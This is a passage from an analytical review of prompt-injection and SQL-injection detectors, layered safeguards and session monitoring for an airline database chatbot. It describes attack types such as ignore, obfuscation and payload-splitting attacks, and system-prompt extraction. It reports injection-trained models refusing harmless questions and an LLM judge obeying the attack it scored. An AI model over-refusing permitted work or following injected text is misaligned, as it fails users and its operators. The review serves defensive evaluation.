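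The LLM judges had a different weakness. GPT-3.5 sometimes followed the attack it was meant to score, and Gakh and Bahsi found that an attacker could also mislead a GPT-4o judge. They attribute this to the way Rebuff inserts the user's text into the judge's prompt, so a stronger model alone would not fix it.

In tests of the complete products, LLM Guard caught 99.9% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 12.7%. Vigil had no false positives but caught only 83.8%, partly because it usually requires two methods to agree. Rebuff caught 98.1% with a false positive rate of 3.4%, after the researchers had repaired two of its components.

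These scores probably overstate how well the classifiers would work for a database chatbot. Gakh and Bahsi produced all 11,000 attacks from a handful of techniques, and for several methods they chose the threshold on the same messages they used for the scores. More importantly, all the attacks sought the chatbot's instructions, which airline customers rarely ask about, whereas someone trying to steal bookings uses the same vocabulary as a customer checking one.

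### Intent comparison in PromptSleuth

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, start from the observation that attackers can change their wording endlessly but still have to get an unauthorised task into the chatbot's work. Their detector, released in August 2025, therefore ignores the wording as far as possible. It works in three steps, all of which a language model carries out:

1. The model summarises the operator's instructions and the user's message as short task descriptions of two to five words, such as "manage email" or "send API token" (a token is a kind of password for software).
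2. It compares each task in the message with the permitted tasks and labels each pair "related" or "unrelated".
3. It groups the related tasks together. If a task from the message is left outside the group, PromptSleuth flags the whole message.

The researchers tested PromptSleuth on two existing collections and on their own new one, PromptSleuth-Bench, which adds newer techniques such as emotional pressure and messages that mix several tasks. The table compares two versions of PromptSleuth, one using GPT-4.1-mini and one using GPT-5-mini, with two earlier detectors. PromptArmor asks a language model to find injections, and DataSentinel is a fine-tuned model.

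| Test set | Measure | DataSentinel | PromptArmor | PromptSleuth, GPT-4.1-mini | PromptSleuth, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel's own test set | Recall | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| | False positive rate | 0% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| PromptSleuth-Bench | Recall | 33.3% | 91.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| | False positive rate | 5.0% | 9.3% | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| AgentDojo | Recall | 51.2% | 88.3% | 94.7% | 96.6% |
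| | False positive rate | 0.01% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.4% |

DataSentinel made no errors on its own test set but missed two thirds of the attacks in PromptSleuth-Bench. PromptSleuth missed far fewer, although with GPT-4.1-mini it flagged one in seven of the benchmark's harmless messages because the model treated part of a document as a task. Using GPT-5-mini almost eliminated these false alarms, but a check then took 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for a trivial question to the same model. With GPT-4.1-mini, a check took only about a quarter of a second longer than a trivial question. With the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano, PromptSleuth missed 44% of the attacks in a sample of 100 messages, so the method depends heavily on how well the model summarises.

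PromptSleuth-Bench also suits PromptSleuth, which flags tasks unrelated to the permitted one. In a typical example, the chatbot's job is to translate a sentence into Spanish, and the attacker wants it to say a particular word instead. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks from another research group, suits the method less well. An injection in AgentDojo may turn a request for the cheapest hotel into a request for the most expensive one. PromptSleuth reduces both requests to "book hotel", and Wang, Zhang and Gu acknowledge that their method has trouble separating them.

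An airline's chatbot regularly has to distinguish a passenger who asks for their own booking from a thief who asks for someone else's, though both are looking up a booking. PromptSleuth's prompt tells the model to summarise tasks as abstractly as possible, so the summary is likely to omit whose booking was requested, which is the detail that makes the thief's request an attack. A more careful description of the permitted task, such as "own bookings only", might help, but a row-level rule in the database enforces that condition more reliably.

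### Explicit rules in AgentWatcher

PromptSleuth lets the model decide what "unrelated" means. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, April 2026) gives the model written rules instead. Under one rule, text counts as an injection if it gives the agent instructions that take control away from the original task. Under another, instructions that the task itself requires do not count. An operator can add more rules, for instance that if the user asked the agent to read an email from Alice, instructions in that email are harmless.

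Just before the agent acts, AgentWatcher uses the internal activity of the agent or another model to find the passages that most influenced the planned action. A monitor model receives these passages along with the user's task, the planned action and the rules. It writes a short explanation, often citing a rule by number, then gives its verdict and quotes the suspected injection. An administrator who disagrees with a verdict can see which rule to change, which a probability alone would not show.

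The figures below are attack success rates, which differ from recall because many attacks fail even without a detector. On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 73% to 71%. On WASP, a set of tasks for agents that use websites, it cut the attack success rate from 31% to 2%, and the agent completed no fewer ordinary tasks. PIGuard, a fine-tuned detector, cut the rate on WASP to 13%, but the agent completed only 8% of its ordinary tasks.

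It is hard to say how much of this comes from the rules, because Wang, Zou and colleagues also trained the monitor on 20,000 examples and showed it only the most relevant passages. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a general-purpose safety model that also accepts operators' own instructions, reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to between 5% and 7%. AgentWatcher is designed only for indirect injection, not for a passenger who directly asks for other people's bookings, although a developer could presumably write a rule for that case.

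### Familiar detectors on unfamiliar data

A detector's high score on a test set is useful to the airline only if it predicts how the detector will perform on the airline's own data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested this in October with fifteen detectors and three collections of text. BIPIA contains emails, tables and code with planted instructions. The other two, from AgentDojo and τ-bench, contain data that software tools return to an agent. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, using databases.

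To get harmless results, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in the two simulations without running a language model. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls, and labeled every result that changed as injected. In τ-bench, the attacks were in the retailer's product names, so the airline data served only to measure false alarms. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in the collection and measured recall at that threshold.

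PIGuard had the best recall on BIPIA, 95.1%, but caught only 2.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo. Its published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, though none of the attacks that Liu used for the main test. Seeing an attack's wording in training was not enough for PIGuard to catch it reliably. It had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short messages instead of product data. It caught 52.1% of the results containing those attacks and 55.8% of the results containing the nine it had never seen.

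Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both simulations, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 100% of those in τ-bench. Liu found none of the test attacks in the parts of the detector's training data that were checked, but the training texts had the same form as the test texts, which were tool results with instructions planted in them. On BIPIA, Horizon-Labs caught only 37.7% of attacks. An airline that wants to screen database rows should therefore look for a detector trained on database rows or similar text.

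The next table collects results for the two best-known detectors. Recall and false positive rates are measured at each detector's default threshold, except for recall in Liu's tests. The table covers the studies above and *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a paper on injections that take effect only when some condition is met.

| Test | Prompt Guard 2: recall | Prompt Guard 2: false positive rate | Protect AI v2: recall | Protect AI v2: false positive rate |
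|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim: varied attacks, harmless messages about security | 37% | 15% | 86% | 22% |
| Wang, Zhang and Gu: existing attack collection | 41% | 0% | | |
| *Defusing Explosive Prompts*: triggered injections | 14% | | | |
| Liu: AgentDojo | 69% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Liu: τ-bench | 58% | 0% | 10% | 67% |
| Liu: BIPIA | 10% | | 0.7% | |

Prompt Guard 2 rarely raises a false alarm on tool results, but it missed more than half of the attacks in four of these six tests. Protect AI's model caught 98.6% of the attacks in Gakh and Bahsi's comparison. At its default setting, however, it flagged two thirds of the harmless τ-bench results, which were ordinary retail and airline records, and would have interrupted 80% of the tasks. With the threshold high enough to avoid these false alarms, it caught one attack in ten.

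Further training on one's own attacks can still leave a detector unable to recognize variations of them, and can make it flag more harmless text. Wang, Zhang and Gu fine-tuned a detector until it classified every message in a collection correctly. They then changed the content of the attacks but kept their structure, and the detector missed 85 out of 100. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 raised its false positive rate on ordinary Wikipedia text from zero to 47% by the last round of training.

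When test examples come from the same sources as the training examples, a classifier can do well partly by recognising where a text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows this with 18 datasets and classifiers that read a model's internal activity. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, was 0.996 in a standard test on held-out examples and 0.912 when Fomin left a whole dataset out of the training and tested on it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how reliable detectors' confidence is on new attacks, points out that each common dataset covers only one part of the problem, such as direct attacks or planted instructions.

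### What defences learn instead of intent

A defence that fails on unfamiliar text may have learned shortcuts rather than what distinguishes attacks from harmless text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) looked for three such shortcuts: treating later parts of a prompt as suspicious, reacting to particular words, and doing badly on topics missing from the training data.

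Two of the defences Li and colleagues tested, StruQ and SecAlign, fine-tune the chatbot's own model to ignore injected instructions, so they are not detectors. The researchers applied both to Llama 3 and Mistral. To test the effect of position, they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and recorded whether the model answered or refused each. The table shows the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

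| Model | Accuracy, first question | Accuracy, second question | Refused, first question | Refused, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 68.0% | 62.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 60.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 55.0% | 29.5% | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 45.5% | 48.6% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 29.9% | 19.1% | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 30.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 89.6% |

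Training against injection made the models refuse the second question far more often, even though it was harmless. The same happened with expert-level science questions. When a prompt contained five questions, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to answer each one than the one before it. This behaviour is partly defensible, because many injections add a task at the end of a prompt and the models had trained on such injections. But customers also add requests this way, as in "When is my flight, and can I add a bag?"

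To test the effect of topic, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on three exams whose subjects were far from the defences' training data. Mistral's average fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and 10.1% with SecAlign. Llama 3's fell from 31.6% to 22.4% with SecAlign. Much of the fall probably comes from the position of the second question rather than the topic, because the averages match those of the two-question test in nearly every case. Accuracy on the first questions is a better measure of the effect of unfamiliar topics, and on MMLU it fell by between 8 and 16 percentage points. One of the three exams, a mathematics competition, could not show any loss because neither model answered any of its questions correctly even without the defences.

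The trigger-word test is the most relevant here because it included five actual detectors. Li and colleagues ran 113 harmless messages, each containing three words common in attacks, then removed those words and ran the messages again.

| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
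| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The trigger words caused most of the false alarms from Protect AI's model and Prompt Guard 2, but not most of those from the other three detectors. Lakera Guard still flagged nearly half of the messages without the words, and the detectors from FMOPS and Deepset flagged almost all messages with or without them. The latter two also flagged about 65% of a separate set of ordinary harmless messages.

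### Harmless messages with alarming words

Database users have good reasons to write messages that look dangerous. An airline passenger may ask the chatbot to delete a booking, drop the second passenger or update a date of birth, and DELETE, DROP and UPDATE are also SQL commands. The name O'Brien contains an apostrophe, which is a classic sign of SQL injection. People also correct themselves, so they may naturally type "ignore my last message, I meant Tuesday". A gate agent may need to override a seat assignment.

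None of the tests of over-blocking used messages like these, so the airline can't take its false positive rate from them. They do show how often a detector can flag harmless text that resembles attacks. Shire and Kim trained a detector based on DeBERTa, a small language model that many detectors use. On the usual kind of test, it had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless messages. They then gave it 872 harmless messages about security and related topics from public collections, and it flagged 31%.

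A higher threshold would not have solved this. In one training run, the detector wrongly gave about a third of the harmless messages in the full stress test a score of 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tried every threshold, and the lowest false positive rate on the public messages that kept F1 at 0.95 or above was 23%. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on test messages written in the same style, but many remained on the messages from public collections. Shire and Kim's keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks and flagged 23% of the harmless messages in the stress test.

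Models trained to resist injection can overreact to single words in the same way. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a study of how such training affects agents, tested models on 61 harmless texts containing words like "ignore" and "override". A model trained with StruQ refused about 70% of them, including an explanation of how to ignore spacing differences when comparing two versions of a program. Training with SecAlign led to refusals of 3% to 7% of the everyday texts, but 45% to 65% of those that also concerned security.

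Some newer models flag far fewer harmless messages. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a collection of harmless messages that each contain one, two or three trigger words. Of the messages with three, LLaDA-Guard flagged none, Qwen3Guard 3.5% and Granite 10.6%. Li and colleagues found that Protect AI's model flagged 54% of what appear to be the same 113 messages. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a model that reasons before giving a verdict flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts with violent-sounding words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

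So over-blocking is avoidable, but these newer models are mostly general safety filters, which look for many kinds of harmful content, and a low false positive rate does not measure how many injections they catch. Llama Guard 3, an older filter of this type, flagged fewer harmless security messages than Shire and Kim's own detectors but caught only 42% of the attacks. The airline would need the false positive rate and the detection rate for the same model, at the same threshold, on messages from its own customers.

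### How far does intent comparison solve this?

Supporters of intent comparison would expect these failures from detectors that judge text without knowing the task. Summarizing a message as "cancel booking" removes any alarming words, and an attacker who rewrites the message ten times is still requesting the same forbidden task. Wang, Zhang and Gu can cite DataSentinel's collapse on new attacks, where PromptSleuth's recall stayed above 94%.

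*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) supports the same view with tests on documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. The first version of Prompt Guard caught 90% of the attacks but flagged 69% of the harmless documents. Without the user's question, it could not distinguish a how-to guide from an injected instruction. Protect AI's classifier caught 88.8% of the attacks and flagged 7% of the harmless documents. The paper's own detector, which takes the question into account, caught about 99% of the attacks and more than halved the false positives.

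Liu's results are less encouraging. Liu gave two general-purpose language models the user's request along with each tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. At a false positive rate of 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two simulations. They caught more than most of the small detectors but fewer than Horizon-Labs, which was not given the request. When Liu gave the user's request to Sheltron, a small detector that can accept it, false positives on τ-bench rose from 4% to 70%. Sheltron's developers had not documented that use, so the request may have been the wrong input.

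Neither of Liu's judges caught more than 20% of the BIPIA injections that ask for a harmless but completely unrelated task. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because intent comparison should catch these injections most easily. Liu's question to the judges was mainly about unwanted actions, and a question about unrelated tasks might have worked better. PromptSleuth uses that question, and its results suggest that it helps. Both sets of results fit the idea that intent comparison works when the developer has described the relevant kind of mismatch but does not recognise bad intent in general.

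That makes intent comparison useful to the airline against requests clearly outside the chatbot's job, such as a passenger asking for a list of database tables or staff passwords. It should also wrongly block fewer requests to delete a booking than keyword rules do. Written rules could extend it to requests closer to the permitted task, but Fei and Yang found that models make mistakes even when given explicit permissions to follow. Intent comparison also wouldn't catch the gate agent who looks up a former partner, because looking up passengers is a permitted task.

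## Test of a three-layer detector in front of a database

The tests above ran classifiers on isolated texts, without a database. In May 2026, Motlagh and colleagues published a test closer to the airline's situation. They put three detectors around a chatbot that answers questions from a flight database, and measured what each caught alone and in combination. GPT-4o wrote the SQL, and a MySQL database ran it.

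### The three layers

The input shield converts each message to lower case and compares it with a list. Words such as "update", "delete", "drop" and "ignore" count as high risk, while punctuation that often appears in SQL injection, such as semicolons, counts as low risk. The shield labels the message with its risk level and passes it on.

The threat classifier is Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft language model that can run on an ordinary processor. Motlagh and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,700 records drawn at random from two public collections. The attacks came from a collection of SQL injection commands, and the harmless examples came from AirDialogue, a collection of conversations between customers and agents about flights. The classifier labels each message as a threat or not. It is meant to flag attempts to change the database, learn about its infrastructure or slow it down, as well as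 text that resembles known injections.

The SQL filter checks the query GPT-4o wrote. It first rejects any query with a character outside a permitted set, then any query with a banned word. The banned words follow the categories of sqlmap, an open-source tool for testing websites for SQL injection. They include commands that change data (UPDATE, DELETE), manage accounts (GRANT, REVOKE) or control the server (SHUTDOWN, SLEEP), but also JOIN, UNION and GROUP BY, which combine or summarise data.

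"When is my flight to Paris?" should pass all three layers. It has no listed word, it resembles the AirDialogue conversations, and a simple SELECT query can answer it. "Please drop the second passenger from my booking" would set off the shield because it contains the word "drop".

### Results by layer

Motlagh and colleagues tested five types of attack. Direct SQL injection puts SQL code in the chat message. In an ignore attack, the attacker tells the model to disregard its restrictions. A completion attack exploits the model's tendency to continue unfinished text. An obfuscation attack disguises the request with an encoding or unclear wording. A combination attack mixes such techniques with SQL injection, for example to get server details along with ordinary flight information.

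| Attack type | Shield: F1 | Classifier: F1 | SQL filter: F1 | Classifier and filter: recall | All three: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL injection | 6.9% | 96.3% | 88.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Completion | 0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Obfuscation | 0% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Ignore | 55.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Combination | 9.1% | 81.3% | 94.4% | 100% | 100% |
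| **False positive rate** | 2.20% | 2.70% | 0% | 2.70% | 4.86% |

The shield did best on ignore attacks, probably because "ignore" is on its list. It caught almost no direct SQL injection, although such messages are full of suspicious punctuation. Presumably the shield labelled messages low-risk when punctuation was the only warning sign, and that label did not count as a detection.

Motlagh and colleagues describe several F1 scores as shares of attacks detected, which makes the classifier look better than it was. On combination attacks, its F1 was 81% but its recall was 68%, so it missed nearly a third of them. The filter caught all the ones the classifier missed.

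Adding the shield to the other two layers left recall unchanged for every type of attack and raised the false positive rate from 2.70% to 4.86%. F1 on combination attacks fell from 95.2% to 91.4%. Motlagh and colleagues conclude that each layer makes a "substantial contribution", but their results don't support this for the shield, at least when the other two layers are present. The shield was more useful without the classifier. The shield and SQL filter together caught between 82% and 96% of each attack type, and slightly more direct injections than the filter alone.

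### The counts behind the percentages

The published percentages are precise enough to estimate the number of test messages from. A recall of 68.42% fits 13 of 19 attacks, and 89.47% fits 17 of 19. Larger multiples of 19 would also fit these recalls, but not the F1 scores. The false positive rates fit about 185 legitimate messages, with four false alarms from the shield, five from the classifier and nine from the two together. All the counts in the table below are inferred this way rather than published, and some may be off by one because the published percentages do not always agree with each other.

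| Attack type | Attacks | Classifier misses | SQL filter misses | Joint misses | Joint misses expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL injection | 28 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Completion | 51 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Obfuscation | 20 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ignore | 100 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Combination | 19 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | 218 | 17 | 17 | 1 | 1.7 |

The classifier and filter together have the same published precision, recall and F1 for completion attacks as for combination attacks, but a different accuracy. This looks like a copying error. The recall of 100% is still probably right, because all three layers together also reached 100% on completion attacks and the shield caught none of them.

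With so few attacks, the true recall could be well below the measured 100%. A detector that misses 15% of combination attacks would still catch all 19 in about one test out of twenty. As a rule of thumb, if a detector misses none of *n* attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. That is 3% for the 100 ignore attacks, so the ignore result is much more certain than the combination result. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because five false alarms in 185 messages are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 6%.

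The scores also depend on the number of legitimate messages in the test, which the researchers varied from 20 to 180. On combination attacks, the classifier and filter caught every attack, but their F1 fell from 100% with 20 legitimate messages to 88% with 180 because the extra messages brought more false alarms. If the airline received one attack for every 1,000 legitimate messages, a false positive rate of 2.70% would mean about 27 false alarms per attack. With the shield, there would be about 49.

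### How misses and false alarms combine

An attack gets through a stack of detectors only if every layer misses it. If the layers' errors are independent, the stack's miss rate is the product of the individual miss rates, so two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

False alarms work the other way, because one layer is enough to raise one. If layer *i* has false positive rate $f_i$ and the errors are independent, the rate for the whole stack is

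$$f_{\text{stack}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i)$$

The SQL filter raised no false alarms in the test, so only the shield and the classifier matter here:

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)(1 - 0.027) = 0.0484$$

The formula predicts 4.84%, and Motlagh and colleagues measured 4.86%. This agreement is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because independent errors would have produced only about 0.1 shared false alarms in a sample of this size. The inferred counts imply that the two layers never flagged the same legitimate message.

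If the layers are not independent, the stack's false-alarm rate can be anywhere from the largest individual rate to the sum of all the rates, as *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out. Five independent layers, each with the classifier's rate of 2.70%, would wrongly flag 12.8% of legitimate messages. To add layers without adding false alarms, an operator has to make each layer less sensitive, so each catches fewer attacks.

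Even these rules can fail if one layer changes the text the next layer receives. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content. They measured each safeguard alone and estimated from the results that the stack would refuse 60% of benign prompts, but it refused 83%. One of the safeguards scrambles characters in the prompt and another adds instructions to it, so testing each layer alone can't fully represent the stack. The detectors in the database test only label or block text, so the formula should suit them better.

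Combining layers reduces misses more when the layers fail on different attacks. The classifier and filter missed one attack in common, compared with an expected 1.7 if their errors were independent. This is a good sign, but the numbers are tiny. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the same overlap in October on a larger set of 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. One detector was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were large language models acting as judges.

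The patterns missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, compared with the 1.1% expected under the same assumption. These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a catch.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

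$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

Here $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of attacks that all the layers miss, and *g* is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added much less protection than an independent one would have. The patterns and the judge give about 2.1, or roughly two full layers. Judges tend to miss the same attacks partly because they find the same actions difficult. Yang's estimates of how much this explains range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

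This supports the basic design of Motlagh and colleagues. Their classifier uses a language model to judge the user's message, while their filter applies fixed rules to the generated SQL, so the two should be less likely to fail together than two language models reading the same message. But an independent layer can still be weak. Yang's patterns missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud and software-development actions that they were not written for.

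A layer's value depends on what it catches that the other layers miss, and its score in isolation does not show this. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the patterns, the miss rate of the patterns alone fell by a fifth (counting referrals to a human as misses), but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions on its own, but it caught two or three that such groups had failed to block.

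Only one attack seems to have got past both the classifier and the filter, so the shield had just one chance to contribute. Its poor scores alone therefore don't prove that it is useless, and in a larger test it might catch attacks that the other two layers miss. For now, the airline would be accepting a measured increase in false alarms without any demonstrated benefit.

### The cost of banning SQL keywords

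The SQL filter's false positive rate of zero is hard to reconcile with its list of banned words, unless the legitimate test messages needed only very simple queries. Databases usually spread information over several tables. If the airline keeps its customers' bookings in one table and the departure times in another, the Paris question needs a query like this:

`SELECT f.departs_at FROM bookings b JOIN flights f ON b.flight_no = f.flight_no WHERE b.customer_id = 4127 AND f.destination = 'Paris';`

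The filter would reject it because of the word JOIN. It would also reject a query that counts the passengers on each of tomorrow's flights, because such a count normally uses GROUP BY.

*Towards Practical Differential Privacy for SQL Queries* (Johnson, Near and Song, 2017) gives an idea of how often this might happen. Among 8.1 million queries that Uber employees wrote between 2013 and 2016, 62.1% used joins and only 0.57% used unions. A ban on UNION would therefore have blocked very few of these queries, while a ban on joins would have blocked most of them. Airline customers ask simpler questions than Uber analysts, so these figures are a better guide to a chatbot for staff than to one for customers.

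*IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher shares in its text-to-SQL benchmark, which uses Indian public data. Of the 3,679 distinct queries, 94.7% use JOIN and 66.3% use GROUP BY. But the benchmark is designed to require information from several tables, so these shares reflect what demanding questions need more than how often people ask them.

A long list of banned words does not guarantee safety either. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that such lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs, and attackers may find others. For example, an SQL query can combine two tables without the word JOIN, so banning that word may inconvenience honest users more than it restricts attackers.

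Narrower filters avoid much of this problem. *AgentNLQ* (2026) describes a text-to-SQL agent whose filter blocks only statements that change the database, such as INSERT, DELETE and DROP, and allows JOIN and GROUP BY. This is enough to prevent damage to the data, but it doesn't prevent theft.

*GROUND* (2026), a system for business analytics, checks in more detail what the query does. It permits joins only between columns that the organisation has approved for joining. It also requires each query to contain the user's full access restriction, which for the airline would be `customer_id = 4127`. If a query fails a check, the system returns a description of the problem to the model, which can then correct the query or give up, with at most three revisions. This kind of check can stop a query for another passenger's booking, which a list of forbidden words cannot do.

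### Root access and fixed attacks

The chatbot in the test connected to MySQL as root, the administrator account, which can read and change everything. Motlagh and colleagues acknowledge the danger. *SQL Query Engine* (2026), by contrast, opens its database connection in read-only mode. Because the chatbot had root access, the three layers had to stop attacks that would have been harmless if the account had only the permissions it needed. The test therefore does not show how much the detectors would add to a chatbot with sensible permissions.

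The classifier could have done well in training just by distinguishing code from conversation, because its attack examples were SQL commands and its harmless examples were conversations about flights. That would help it catch most of the attacks in the test, which contain SQL or refer to the workings of the database, but not a passenger's polite request for someone else's itinerary, which resembles the harmless examples. The SQL filter would miss that request too. None of the five example attacks that Motlagh and colleagues print is a request of this kind.

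The paper also doesn't state where the legitimate test messages came from. If they also came from AirDialogue, they were similar to the classifier's training data, and its false positive rate could be much higher on other messages. Shire and Kim's detector, for example, raised far more false alarms outside the usual kind of test.

Motlagh and colleagues also fixed the attacks in advance, so no attacker could see which messages the system blocked and try again. An attacker who could do so would need to find only one message that both the classifier and the filter miss. The joint miss rate of one in 218 was measured on prepared attacks, so it does not predict how long that search would take.

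The main limitation that Motlagh and colleagues discuss is that the system handles one SQL command at a time. An obfuscated message might make GPT-4o produce several commands at once, which the system is not designed to handle. They also regard hidden characters and payload splitting as unsolved problems. In payload splitting, an attacker divides a harmful request into parts that look harmless separately. They suggest that future work address obfuscation in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each word influences the others, rather than through more fine-tuning or extra instructions.

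Payload splitting is a particular problem because the system has no memory of earlier messages. Motlagh and colleagues describe the classifier as detecting "behavioral" anomalies and suggest that it can recognise an attack spread over a couple of queries. But the classifier judges each message separately, and none of the published results covers a whole session. If the system has just blocked ten requests from a customer, that has no effect on how it treats the eleventh.

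## Experiments that monitor a user's queries over time

Suppose a gate agent asks the airline's chatbot every day for two weeks whether a certain passenger is on one of that day's flights. Each question is routine, so a detector that checks one message at a time lets it through. The 14 questions together suggest that the agent is tracking that passenger.

A series of messages can also reveal an attack that has not yet succeeded, because each failed attempt leaves a trace. The table lists the main behavioural signals and why an honest user might produce them.

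| Signal | Possible attack | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording of one request | Looking for a wording that gets past the defences | The chatbot misunderstood the question |
| Drift away from the opening topic | Approaching a forbidden request in small steps | A customer with several unrelated questions |
| Sensitive details that add up | Building a profile of one person | An agent rebooking a stranded passenger |
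| Unusual tables or volumes | Copying data with a stolen password | A new job, or an end-of-month report |
| Many refusals | Trial and error | A user who doesn't know what the chatbot may answer |

### How AdvGuard links reworded messages

AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, presented in October, relies mainly on repeated rewording. It protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. Attackers often extract these instructions through a long series of similar requests. AdvGuard uses only the user's messages, not the chatbot's answers, and works in six steps:

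1. **Prompt score.** A fine-tuned DeBERTa model gives each message a score from 0 to 1. AdvGuard can block the message at once if the score is above 0.8.
2. **Similarity graph.** AdvGuard finds the earlier message in the session with the highest cosine similarity to the new one, and links the two if the similarity passes a threshold.
3. **Component score.** Messages that are linked, directly or through others, form a component. Its score is the sum of the similarities on its links.
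4. **Outlier test.** Once a component has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with the session's other components.
5. **Graph classifier.** A small neural network examines the pattern and strength of the links in an unusual component and labels it as an attack or harmless.
6. **Session block.** If the label is "attack", AdvGuard refuses all further messages in the session.

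Here is how the second and third steps would handle five messages, with invented similarities and a threshold of 0.5:

| Message | Aim | Most similar earlier message | Similarity | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learn when the Paris flight leaves | None | | |
| 2 | Learn what rules the chatbot follows | 1 | 0.10 | No |
| 3 | Get more detail about the rules | 2 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 4 | Check the baggage allowance | 1 | 0.35 | No |
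| 5 | Get the exact wording of the rules | 3 | 0.70 | Yes |

Messages 2, 3 and 5 form a component. With $w_{ij}$ as the similarity between linked messages *i* and *j*, its score is

$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij} = 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50$$

Messages 1 and 4 stay on their own. The component is still far too small for the outlier test, so only the prompt score could block anything.

Each new message adds at most one link, so a component of 30 messages has 29. If their average similarity is 0.7, the score is 20.3. Suppose the session also has nine small components that score 1.0 each. The outlier test, known as Grubbs' test, subtracts the mean of all ten scores from the highest score and divides by their standard deviation:

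$$G = \frac{20.3 - 2.93}{6.10} \approx 2.85$$

The cutoff for ten scores is about 2.41 at the 1% significance level that AdvGuard uses, so the component goes to the classifier. The test needs other components for comparison, so it is unclear how it would treat an attacker whose queries are all about the attack.

The classifier is included because honest users also produce large components, for instance when they repeatedly ask for revisions of the same text. Unlike the sum of similarities, the classifier can distinguish a chain, in which each message resembles the one before, from a star, in which every message resembles the same earlier one. However, neither shape is suspicious in itself, and the classifier has no access to the words of the messages.

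### How well AdvGuard worked

Nayan and colleagues took queries from four published attack methods and mixed each set into five collections of harmless queries, at a ratio of one attack to nine harmless. They compared AdvGuard with Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard, two detectors that classify each message separately. The ranges in the table show results across the five harmless collections.

| Attack method | Prompt Guard 2: recall | LLM Guard: recall | AdvGuard: recall |
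|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewording | 95–97% | 92–96% | 91–100% |
| Random changes to known attacks | 91–95% | 93–95% | 93–100% |
| An AI agent trained to attack | 35% | 71–72% | 94–100% |
| Mathematically optimised queries | 57% | 77–78% | 94–99% |

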